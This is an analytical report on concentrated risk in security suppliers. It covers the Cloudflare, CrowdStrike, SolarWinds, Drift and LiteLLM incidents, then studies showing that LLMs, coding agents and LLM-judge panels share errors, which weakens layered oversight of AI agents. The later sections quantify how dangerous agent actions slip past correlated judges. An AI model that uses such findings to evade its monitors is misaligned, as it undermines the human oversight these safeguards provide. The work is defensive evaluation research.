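Some customers found ways around Cloudflare. Sending traffic around a failed filter restores a company's website but leaves it without the filter's protection. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for these customers to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency routing changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone had plans to undo the workarounds.

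### What constant updates mean for AI detectors

Faults in the data that Cloudflare supplied to its machine learning model, and in the software that read the data, caused the Cloudflare outage, not the model itself. An AI detector's safety therefore depends on everything the supplier sends to it after installation, as well as how well the model performs in tests.

Cloudflare sends out a feature file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If one in 100,000 had a disastrous fault, there would be about one disaster a year. No person can review files at that rate, so the checks have to be automatic. Cloudflare had trusted the faulty file because its own systems produced it. After the outage, it decided to check its own configuration files as carefully as data from users, and to add more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network.

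Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its routing software at the time, and the two versions failed differently. Customers on the new version got error pages. On the old version, traffic still went through, but every request got a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots also blocked real people. Websites on the old version that did not use the scores were unaffected.

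Wrong scores may be more dangerous than a crash, because they are easier to overlook. If the duplicates had brought the file to only 150 features, which is within the limit, the model might have scored requests using distorted data without raising an error. A supplier can change the instructions for an LLM-based triage agent just as quickly, and a bad change could make the agent close real alerts at every customer while appearing to work normally.

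Cloudflare called this its worst outage since 2019. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, Cloudflare had another outage less than three weeks later, on 5 December.

### Similar failures in 2026

On 18 August 2026, Microsoft Defender, the security software that comes with Windows, began to crash when users ran scans. CyberInsider reports that the problem followed an update to Defender's threat data and appeared on home computers and on machines that companies manage with Defender for Endpoint. Administrators at first suspected that their machines were infected, much as Cloudflare's engineers had suspected an attack. Restarting the service generally didn't help. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved* reports that some users reinstalled Windows before Microsoft fixed the bug with another update.

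WinFuture's *Windows Defender* (2026) reports that Microsoft had intended to close a security flaw. The flaw may have been ShieldBreak, which let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it through Defender. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Confirms ShieldBreak Defender Flaw, Windows Defender Fix Still Pending* reports that a researcher had published a working attack before Microsoft had a fix. A supplier in that position must either leave every customer exposed while it tests a fix or send out a fix it has barely tested.

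Microsoft has a larger share of the endpoint market than CrowdStrike, but the Defender bug seems to have done much less damage, probably mainly because the computers kept running. People could keep working, and Microsoft could repair Defender over the internet through the same channel that had delivered the fault. However, an attacker can still exploit a computer that runs without a working scanner, but not one that crashes at startup. The harm from the Defender bug would also be harder to measure, because it would consist of infections that a scan might have found.

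Another fault at Microsoft affected security indirectly. In November 2026, Microsoft traced a worldwide outage of Microsoft 365, its email and office service, to a months-old Windows defect and to failures during recovery. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) reports concern about whether critical security alerts had reached the people who needed them. If a company's detection software sends its warnings by email, an email outage can keep anyone from acting on them, even when the software itself is working.

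### The same bug at a small vendor

A vendor of any size could define 21 fields and supply data for only 20, as CrowdStrike did, so market concentration did not cause the bug. To separate the effect of CrowdStrike's size from the effect of its release practice, suppose that the bug crashes every computer that receives the file. A careful vendor first sends each file to 1% of its customers' machines and stops if they crash, while a careless one sends it to all of them at once.

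| | Sent to every machine at once | Sent to 1% of machines first |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of CrowdStrike's size | 8,500,000 crashes | 85,000 crashes |
| Vendor a tenth of that size | 850,000 crashes | 8,500 crashes |

On these assumptions, poor release practice accounts for 99% of the crashes on 19 July. If CrowdStrike had been a tenth of its size, 90% of them would not have happened that day. But if ten vendors of that size replaced CrowdStrike and each made this mistake as often as it did, the long-run number of crashes would be the same, as in the thousand-firm example. Releasing updates in stages reduces both the size of each incident and the long-run total.

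Staged release does not catch every fault. Version 7.11 of the agent went out in stages in February with the mismatch already in it, and nobody noticed because no file had yet used the 21st field. Staging works best for faults that show up quickly on any machine, as the fault in the July file did.

Concentration still added to the harm. If the crashes had been spread over ten incidents, airlines could have taken some of one another's passengers, and repair technicians would have been easier to find.

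On the other hand, customers of a small vendor might have waited longer for help. CrowdStrike found and withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, so computers that were offline during that time were unaffected. Microsoft, a competitor, assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers recover and worked with Amazon and Google on the response. A vendor with a few hundred customers might take most of a day to find the fault, and would be unlikely to get such help from its largest competitor.

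A vendor with a small share of the endpoint market can also do a lot of damage if its customers all do the same critical job. For example, a faulty update from a company that protects most of a country's ambulance dispatch computers could delay ambulances nationwide.

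## Attacks that spread through a trusted supplier

In a supply chain compromise, an attacker reaches many organisations through a supplier they trust. An attacker who takes over the supplier's update system can use the same kind of channel that carried CrowdStrike's faulty file. The compromise can last for months because the attacker wants the customers' computers to keep working, whereas people soon notice a faulty update that crashes them.

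### How attackers altered SolarWinds's updates

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, software that monitors the computers and equipment on an organisation's network. Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service entered SolarWinds's network as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022). SolarWinds's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely ways they got in: exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords, or tricking an employee.

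Programmers write software as readable source code, and a build system turns it into the program that customers install. The attackers put a hidden program on a SolarWinds build server rather than changing the company's stored source code. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the firms that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes how it worked. When a build of Orion began, the hidden program replaced one source file with a version containing a back door (a hidden way to control a computer from outside). It restored the original afterwards, so a programmer who reviewed the stored code would have found nothing wrong. It also checked that the replacement file was compatible, because a failed build would have led developers to investigate.

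The attackers tried the method with test code in October 2019, then added the back door to versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. A digital signature lets a customer's computer check that a file came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The attackers made their change before SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, so the altered files passed this check. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, confirms that the malicious file had SolarWinds's genuine signature. Thousands of customers could each check the signature without detecting the back door.

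SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and comparing the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three. A supplier can therefore add some variety to its own process without its customers having to buy a second product.

### From 18,000 exposed customers to fewer than 100

In testimony to the US Senate, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, CISA's acting director Wales (2021) called organisations that received the malicious update "exposed" and those that the attackers then entered "compromised". The second group was much smaller. The customer totals below come from a company filing that Krebs on Security (2020) reported, and the last two rows are SolarWinds's later estimates.

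| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| All SolarWinds customers | More than 300,000 |
| Orion customers | About 33,000 |
| Customers that downloaded an affected version | Up to 18,000 |
| Customers hacked through the back door | Fewer than 100 |

Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on a server without internet access, so the back door could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds estimated the number of hacked customers from a sample of internet records that showed which servers had communicated with the attackers. The company had an interest in a low figure, but it says government agencies and outside researchers reached similar estimates. Wales told the Senate that the wider campaign had compromised nine federal agencies and some private organisations, most of them in the IT sector.

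The attackers used the back door against fewer than one in 180 of the customers that had downloaded it, because spying on an organisation takes skilled work and each extra victim is another chance of discovery. If each victim had a 2% chance of noticing the intruders, the chance that at least one noticed would be 33% with 20 victims and 87% with 100. *Broken Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, adds that the attackers kept their later tools separate from the original back door. This helped to hide SolarWinds's part in the attack.

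Once inside a chosen network, the attackers usually abused Microsoft's identity software, which checks who is logging in, to read email and files in Office 365. Herr and colleagues consider this the step that turned a large supply chain attack into a crisis. Abusing Microsoft's software also worked without SolarWinds. About 30% of the victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, according to Axios' *The long tail of the SolarWinds breach* (2021). The security firm Malwarebytes, for example, did not use Orion, but the attackers reached some of its email through applications with privileged access to Microsoft's cloud. The attackers also tried to get into CrowdStrike through a company that resold Microsoft's services, but failed. More variety in network monitoring products would not have helped these organisations, because the supplier they had in common was Microsoft.

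### How one customer found the back door

FireEye, a security company, was itself an Orion customer. In late November 2020 it investigated an alert that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. People do this whenever a popular new phone comes out, so the alert would have been easy to ignore. FireEye checked with the employee, who had not registered the phone. Mandia (2021) told Congress what happened next in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*.

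More than 100 FireEye employees investigated the breach, almost around the clock. They found that the intruders had taken tools that FireEye uses to test its customers' defences, but could not work out how they had got in. After nearly every other lead had failed, the investigators examined one of FireEye's SolarWinds servers, converted the whole Orion program back into readable code and found the back door. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the code the next day. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy then used a feature of the back door's code to shut it down, but this did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a network.

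Sharing a supplier helped here, since one customer's discovery protected all the others. If the attackers had altered a product with 50 customers, perhaps none of those customers would have had FireEye's skills. But the malicious updates had been circulating for nearly nine months by then, and Mandia says victims learned of the intrusions only when the police or a business partner told them. FireEye's first clue came from its own login system, which did not depend on SolarWinds.

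CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion. Wales said all the agencies that had reported using them complied within 72 hours. They presumably then had to search their networks for intruders without their usual monitoring product.

### The end of the case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. It accused them of defrauding investors by overstating the company's security practices and understating known risks. This was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed*, an account by two lawyers (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025).

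A judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims in July 2024. The SEC had argued, for instance, that rules on internal accounting controls covered weaknesses in the company's cybersecurity, but the judge held that those rules concern financial transactions. The only claims that survived were about what a security statement on SolarWinds's website said about passwords and access controls. In 2025 the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had followed several of the practices in that statement, including password rules and limits on access based on an employee's role. On 20 November 2025 it dropped the remaining claims "with prejudice", so it cannot bring them again. The SEC (2025) called this an exercise of its discretion and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

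The SEC's lawsuit ended without a penalty for SolarWinds, and renewal rates showed that the company also kept most of its customers. The lawsuit concerned what SolarWinds told investors, so the case's failure does not show that the company protected its build system well. Suppliers in the same position may still face private lawsuits and other regulators.

### Privilege and trust compared with market share

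About 33,000 organisations used Orion, far fewer than use Windows or Office. However, the attackers got much more from each one, because network administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges", as CISA puts it, so that it could monitor everything. Atlantic Council's *Nather in CSO* (2021) quotes Herr and colleagues' term for this kind of software, "linchpin", which means widely used software with significant permissions on which other security programs or critical resources depend.

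Herr and colleagues compare SolarWinds with seven earlier attacks that governments probably backed. Several of the suppliers were little known outside their own markets:

| Product | Who used it | What made it useful to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| EvLog, from Altair Technologies in Canada | Two dozen Fortune 500 companies and ten Western military organisations, by Altair's own account | Nearly all its users were system administrators |
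| Able Desktop, from Able Software | More than 430 Mongolian government agencies used Able's software | Staff used the software every day, and its updates had no signature |
| VeraPort, from WIZVERA | Visitors to South Korean bank and government websites | Many of those sites would not work without it |

Attackers can reach companies even through a standalone consumer product. In 2017 attackers sent a malicious version of CCleaner, a computer maintenance tool, to about 2.27 million users, then targeted a small group of technology and telecommunications companies among them.

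These cases show that a supplier can be worth attacking without having a large share of any market. We can't learn from them how much share matters, because Herr and colleagues chose attacks that resembled SolarWinds, and nobody keeps a list of the suppliers that attackers considered and passed over. Reach and access probably multiply each other's value to an attacker. A widely used program that can only read weather data is of little use to a spy, and so is a program with full access to the systems of a single uninteresting customer.

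AI defensive tools are often widely deployed and have powerful permissions. An endpoint agent runs on every computer, and an AI agent that responds to attacks may have permission to disable accounts or cut machines off from the network. If a supplier adds these powers to a product that 20,000 organisations already use, the product becomes a better target for attackers even though its market share has not changed.

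### Security companies that shared a chatbot

Security companies also buy software, and some of it has nothing to do with security. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, the cloud service where they keep customer records. Drift did this with tokens, which are digital keys that let one program use another without a password each time.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. From about 8 to 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts,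 found that they then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys, which could have let them break into further systems. The attack did not depend on any flaw in Salesforce.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Eight days later Google widened its warning after learning that the intruders had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially stolen. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

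At least twelve of them were security companies or sold security products:

- CRN's *Proofpoint, Tenable, CyberArk Impacted In Third-Party Salesforce Breach* names Proofpoint, Tenable, CyberArk, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Cloudflare, Tanium, Rubrik, Cato Networks and BeyondTrust.
- SecurityWeek's *More Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Salesforce-Salesloft Drift Breach* adds SpyCloud.
- Cyber Daily's *Qualys becomes latest IT security company caught up in Salesloft Drift* adds Qualys.

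The confirmed losses were mostly business records. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks said the intruders had stolen information about their customers, according to The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident*. OODA Loop's *More Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Salesforce-Salesloft Drift Breach* reports that the data at Proofpoint, SpyCloud, Tanium and Tenable included business contact details and information from support cases. Those four companies reported no evidence that the intruders had reached other systems or misused the data. Tenable replaced its credentials and removed Drift. These are the companies' own early statements, and the stolen data could still be misused later. But nothing in the statements suggests that the intruders altered a security product or disabled anyone's defences.

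The theft matters here because competing security vendors shared a supplier. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Cato Networks all sell protection for companies' network connections, so a buyer could have switched from one to another and still had its details in a Salesforce account that Drift could access. The buyer would have had no contract with Salesloft and probably would not have known that the chatbot on its security vendor's website had access to its support requests. Even a list of the components in each security product would not reveal this dependence.

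Not every company that shared the supplier suffered a loss. The identity company Okta reported that it had stopped an attempted attack through Drift, according to CRN's *5 Cybersecurity Vendors Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach*. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* points out that heavy reliance on connections to customers' systems makes a sales product both more valuable and riskier. An AI triage agent likewise becomes more useful and riskier with each system it can search.

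### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software. LiteLLM is a library for sending requests to different companies' AI models. The added code searched each computer it ran on for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers. PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours.

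LiteLLM's maintainers said they believed the break-in had started with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that ran as part of their build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy days earlier, and a scanner in that position can often read the credentials that developers use to publish their software. Security researchers attributed both attacks to the same group, TeamPCP. The link is therefore well supported, though it rests largely on the maintainers' own reconstruction of the attack.

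The attack could have spread very widely, because programmers and automated systems normally download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Only those that fetched a new version during those few hours received the malicious code. Projects already locked to an earlier version did not. Far fewer victims have been confirmed. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, said the attack had affected it. Other victims may not have come forward, or may not know that someone copied their credentials.

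A company that uses LiteLLM to switch between two model providers has to give it access keys for both. An attacker who steals the keys from LiteLLM can run up charges with either provider. The company may then have to cancel both sets of keys at once, leaving it without a backup until it issues new ones.

### Large and small suppliers as targets

Buying from many small suppliers to reduce shared failures may increase a buyer's risk of having a compromised supplier. Small suppliers may be easier to break into, since a company of ten people may have no full-time security staff, and an attacker can try dozens of such companies until one proves careless. The buyer also depends on more companies. If each supplier independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised each year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 2.5% with five suppliers and 22% with fifty.

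That calculation counts compromises but leaves out how much an attacker gains from each. A break-in at one of fifty narrow suppliers may expose a single function, while a break-in at a platform may expose most of a company's defences. A large supplier can also be cheaper to attack per customer. Suppose it costs an attacker $200,000 to break into a supplier with 100 customers, and $5 million to break into one with 10,000. The large supplier costs 25 times as much to attack, but the cost per customer is $500 instead of $2,000. Herr and colleagues make a similar point about SolarWinds, arguing that breaking into even a tenth as many organisations directly and at the same time would have taken an enormous effort.

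A criminal with $200,000 can't afford to attack the large supplier, even if the attack would cost little per customer. Small suppliers therefore face many more possible attackers, while large ones face the few with the most money and patience, such as intelligence services. Neither group is clearly safer. A buyer that mainly fears common criminals has good reason to prefer a well-defended large supplier, but a foreign ministry has less reason to, because intelligence services may target it.

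A larger supplier may give spies more organisations to choose from without greatly increasing the number they attack. The SolarWinds attackers could have chosen among thousands of organisations but used the back door against fewer than 100. If SolarWinds' Orion software had had twice as many customers, they might have picked better targets and still attacked about the same number. How many organisations attackers can reach depends on how much work each intrusion takes. The malicious code in LiteLLM collected credentials automatically, so the number of victims could grow with the number of organisations that installed it.

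The argument for large suppliers also assumes that they use their resources well. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a panel of government and private experts, examined the case in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to verify logins to consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's systems let the key work for business and government accounts too, so the hackers could have opened almost any mailbox in Microsoft's cloud email service.

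The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a large outage, and had not yet built an automatic replacement system. It still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It had found no evidence for this explanation but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

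One failure at Microsoft doesn't show that large suppliers are worse than small ones. The Board also found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, such as automatic key replacement. Those companies had comparable resources, so the difference came from how they used them. Buyers can therefore infer little from a supplier's size about whether it replaces its keys.

The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It paid for a more expensive licence that recorded when someone opened a message, and its staff had written their own rule to flag unusual access. Customers with cheaper licences did not get those records. CISA had pointed out this gap more than two years earlier, during the SolarWinds investigation.

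## Whether different AI tools make the same mistakes

In experiments, AI models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Adding a second model usually helps, but much less than it would if the models' mistakes were independent. This matters to a company that buys its second safeguard from a different vendor in the hope of getting an independent check, though nearly all of the evidence comes from laboratory tests of general models, not from security products on sale.

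### Programs written separately from the same instructions

The best-known evidence long predates language models. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programs failed together too often for their failures to be independent.

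Each program was extremely reliable on its own, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry. Some supporters of N-version programming, the use of several program versions that vote, criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

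Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The systems ran 23 models in total, and each model had to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an entrance test of 200 cases. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random cases. Of these programs, 27 never failed, but there were 429 cases on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

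Most of the faulty programs had the same geometric mistake. Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is enormous, but a circle just wide enough for the two outermost points will contain all three. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. It seems to affect about 419 cases in a million, so a program with this bug has a 92% chance of passing the entrance test.

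Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in threes and let the majority decide each case. A single program failed 387 times on average, while the 17,296 possible trios averaged 131 failures, and 68% of the trios never failed.

Voting worked much better against mistakes that the programs did not share. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures, but any two correct programs in a trio with it can outvote it. The circle bug was harder to outvote because many programs shared it. The published figures are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs having the bug, which would put at least two of them in 31% of trios. Voting would then have reduced failures from this bug by only about a sixth, from an average of 157 per program to 131 per trio, while removing nearly all other failures. None of the Codex programs that passed the entrance test ever failed, so one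 of them alone would have done better than the average trio.

The previous experiment used only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, it compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently.

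| Programs that vote | Share of the ideal gain | Share when all come from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 43% | 27% |
| Five | 44% | 24% |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 with one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five, where 1 means passing every test. Mixing models helped more than mixing languages, and changing the prompt made little difference. But no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair of models reached 0.97, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which was part of that pair, reached 0.98 alone.

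Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had the same underlying fault, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Counting how often tools fail on the same test may therefore underestimate how much they have in common. An attacker who understood the underlying weakness might be able to design an input that defeats all of the tools.

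The researchers left out the largest models, partly because of cost, and excluded problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed. They argue that contest problems should favour independent errors, since the instructions are clear and each problem has one correct behaviour. Security work rarely has such clear instructions or a single correct behaviour.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

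*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

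More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On the Stanford questions, the researchers' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's measure adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

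A security team that shortlists only the most accurate models may end up with models that make unusually similar mistakes. Those models could still be the best choice. If two weak filters each miss 20% of attacks and a third of those misses overlap, 6.7% of attacks get past both. If two strong filters each miss 5% and four-fifths of those misses overlap, 4% get past both. The strong pair is safer, even though adding its second filter only reduces missed attacks from 5% to 4%.

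The 60% figure also doesn't apply directly to safeguards. A filter that either allows or blocks an action can give only one wrong answer for each input, so two filters that both err on the same input always give the same wrong answer. For such tools, a more useful measure is how often both err on the same input.

Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. Their stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to fail the same tests as other models, apparently because the weaker ones shared simple errors. For example, 254 programs for one problem used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and 209 of them came from four models. The strongest models avoided this mistake. Whether better models are more alike may therefore depend on whether they still make the simple mistakes that weaker models share.

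Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews, but about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was a mistake. But the result shows that firms' decisions can be far from independent even when they choose among different models. Similarly, an attack that one vendor's model classifies as harmless could be missed by many others.

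### Whether it helps to choose a different company

Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company were 2.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong answer on the Stanford leaderboard, and 6.6 points more likely on the larger one. A more recent study of AI agents in financial markets found no such effect.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and recorded how much each would buy or sell. The price of an asset differed from its true value, and a sensible trader would respond to the gap. The researchers removed the part of each model's response that the gap explained and compared what was left. This leftover behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models, but sharing a provider did not predict the correlation.

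Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers to questions that have a right answer, while the other study measured correlation in the leftover behaviour of trading agents. That behaviour may be reasonable, such as buying less when prices are volatile, so two agents can be correlated without either making a mistake.

The studies also differ in size. The 349 models on the larger leaderboard form more than 60,000 pairs, enough to detect a small effect. The seven trading models form only 21 pairs. They came from four companies, with no more than two models from each, so at most three pairs shared a company, too few to rule out an effect of a few points. Kim and colleagues' smallest test, in which 20 models rated job applicants, had the same problem. The estimated effect of a shared company was 2.1 points, nearly the same as on the Stanford leaderboard, but too uncertain to distinguish from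 zero. A shared developer therefore probably makes models somewhat more alike, but less than many buyers might expect.

Other results fit this view. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine families (groups of related models from one provider). On a mix of fairly easy questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On harder questions, it was 0.40 within and 0.38 across.

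Lower correlation between their errors may not make a pair of safeguards much safer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, which is closer than correlation to what happens when two safeguards miss an attack. They used 15 open models from five families and read each model's judgement from its internal calculations instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal calculations, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

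This happens because the number of shared misses also depends on how accurate each model is. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. A buyer would therefore learn much more from testing a particular pair of tools than from checking that they come from different companies.

Different models can also make the same mistake because they read the same false information. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which AI agents received eight comments every round claiming that the asset's fair value was overstated. When every trader was one of these agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. With neutral comments, every trade the agents made pushed the price in the right direction. Each simulated market used only one model, but all three models tested were misled. Security tools from unrelated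 vendors often read the same reports about new threats, so a false report could mislead several of them at once.

### What two tools can share

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share, any of which could lead them to make the same mistakes. Using a different vendor reliably changes only one of the six.

| What they share | How it can cause a shared mistake | Does a different vendor solve it? |
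|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learn from the same insecure code or the same examples planted by an attacker | Usually not |
| Model ancestry | Both descend from the same base model, or one learned from the other, so an attack on one also works on the other | Partly |
| Training methods and vendor | Both have the same habits, and a judge may favour text from its own model | Yes |
| Surrounding software and instructions | Both have the same configuration flaw or read the same malicious text | Not by itself |
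| Method of checking | Both rely on learned patterns, so neither catches what a fixed rule or a proof would | No |
| What the check compares against | Both follow a written requirement that is itself wrong | No |

As evidence that models learn similar weaknesses, Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same kinds of coding error.

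Tools can all work as designed and still make the same mistake, which is why the last row of the table is easy to overlook. If a company's written policy doesn't forbid an AI agent from emailing customer lists to outsiders, every judge that follows the policy may approve such an email. Ron and colleagues found a milder example in the missile specification, which did not make clear how programs should measure a certain angle. Two methods were equivalent in exact arithmetic but could give different answers once a program allowed for rounding. Some Gemini programs used a different method from the researchers' reference program, so they failed on cases very close to the limit.

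Ghanem's claim that AI systems that build, defend and test software will fail together remains a hypothesis. Researchers have measured shared errors between pairs of programs and between models that judge other models, but Ghanem knows of no direct measurement across all three roles. The list of six items that tools may share also doesn't show how much each one matters. Two tools could share four of them and still complement each other well, or share only one and have the same critical blind spot.

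### Panels of AI judges

An organisation that doesn't trust one LLM judge can ask several to vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

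The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To convert this into a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. (This is a different measure from Yang's effective number of layers.)

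The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A company that lets an AI agent act whenever its judges are unanimous may be taking a much larger risk than it realises.

A company could instead block an action whenever any judge objects. The panel looks more useful under this rule, because all nine judges were wrong on only 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while the best judge alone was wrong on 282. If the judges' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. Blocking on any objection would also cause many false alarms, since at least one judge was wrong on 710 pairs.

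One weakness of the study is that many sentence pairs are ambiguous. If all nine judges chose a reasonable reading that most people did not, Kohli would count it as a shared error. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only about 2.7 votes. In another test, where the judges picked the better of two chatbot replies and the right answer was clearer, the panel was worth 2.0 votes. It was correct 92.7% of the time in that test, compared with 95.5% for its best member.

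Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Two judges from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the panel's worth fell to 1.9 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

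The average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Estimates from pairwise correlations were only 2.1–2.3%. Voting can only choose among the answers the models gave, so no voting method could have solved more than 94.8% of the problems. However, 17 is a small number, and an error in the benchmark's answer key could look the same as a failure of every model.

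### Fixed rules beside an AI judge

An LLM judge may share fewer mistakes with a very different kind of safeguard. Yang tested this on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that checked the text of each action for suspicious patterns. The other four were LLM judges: three Claude models and GPT-5.5.

Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, about 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The fixed rules missed 13.4% on their own. But when Yang combined them with one of those judges, only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Adding the rules to that judge worked much better than adding the other judge, even though the rules were less accurate, because the rules and the judge missed fewer of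 the same actions.

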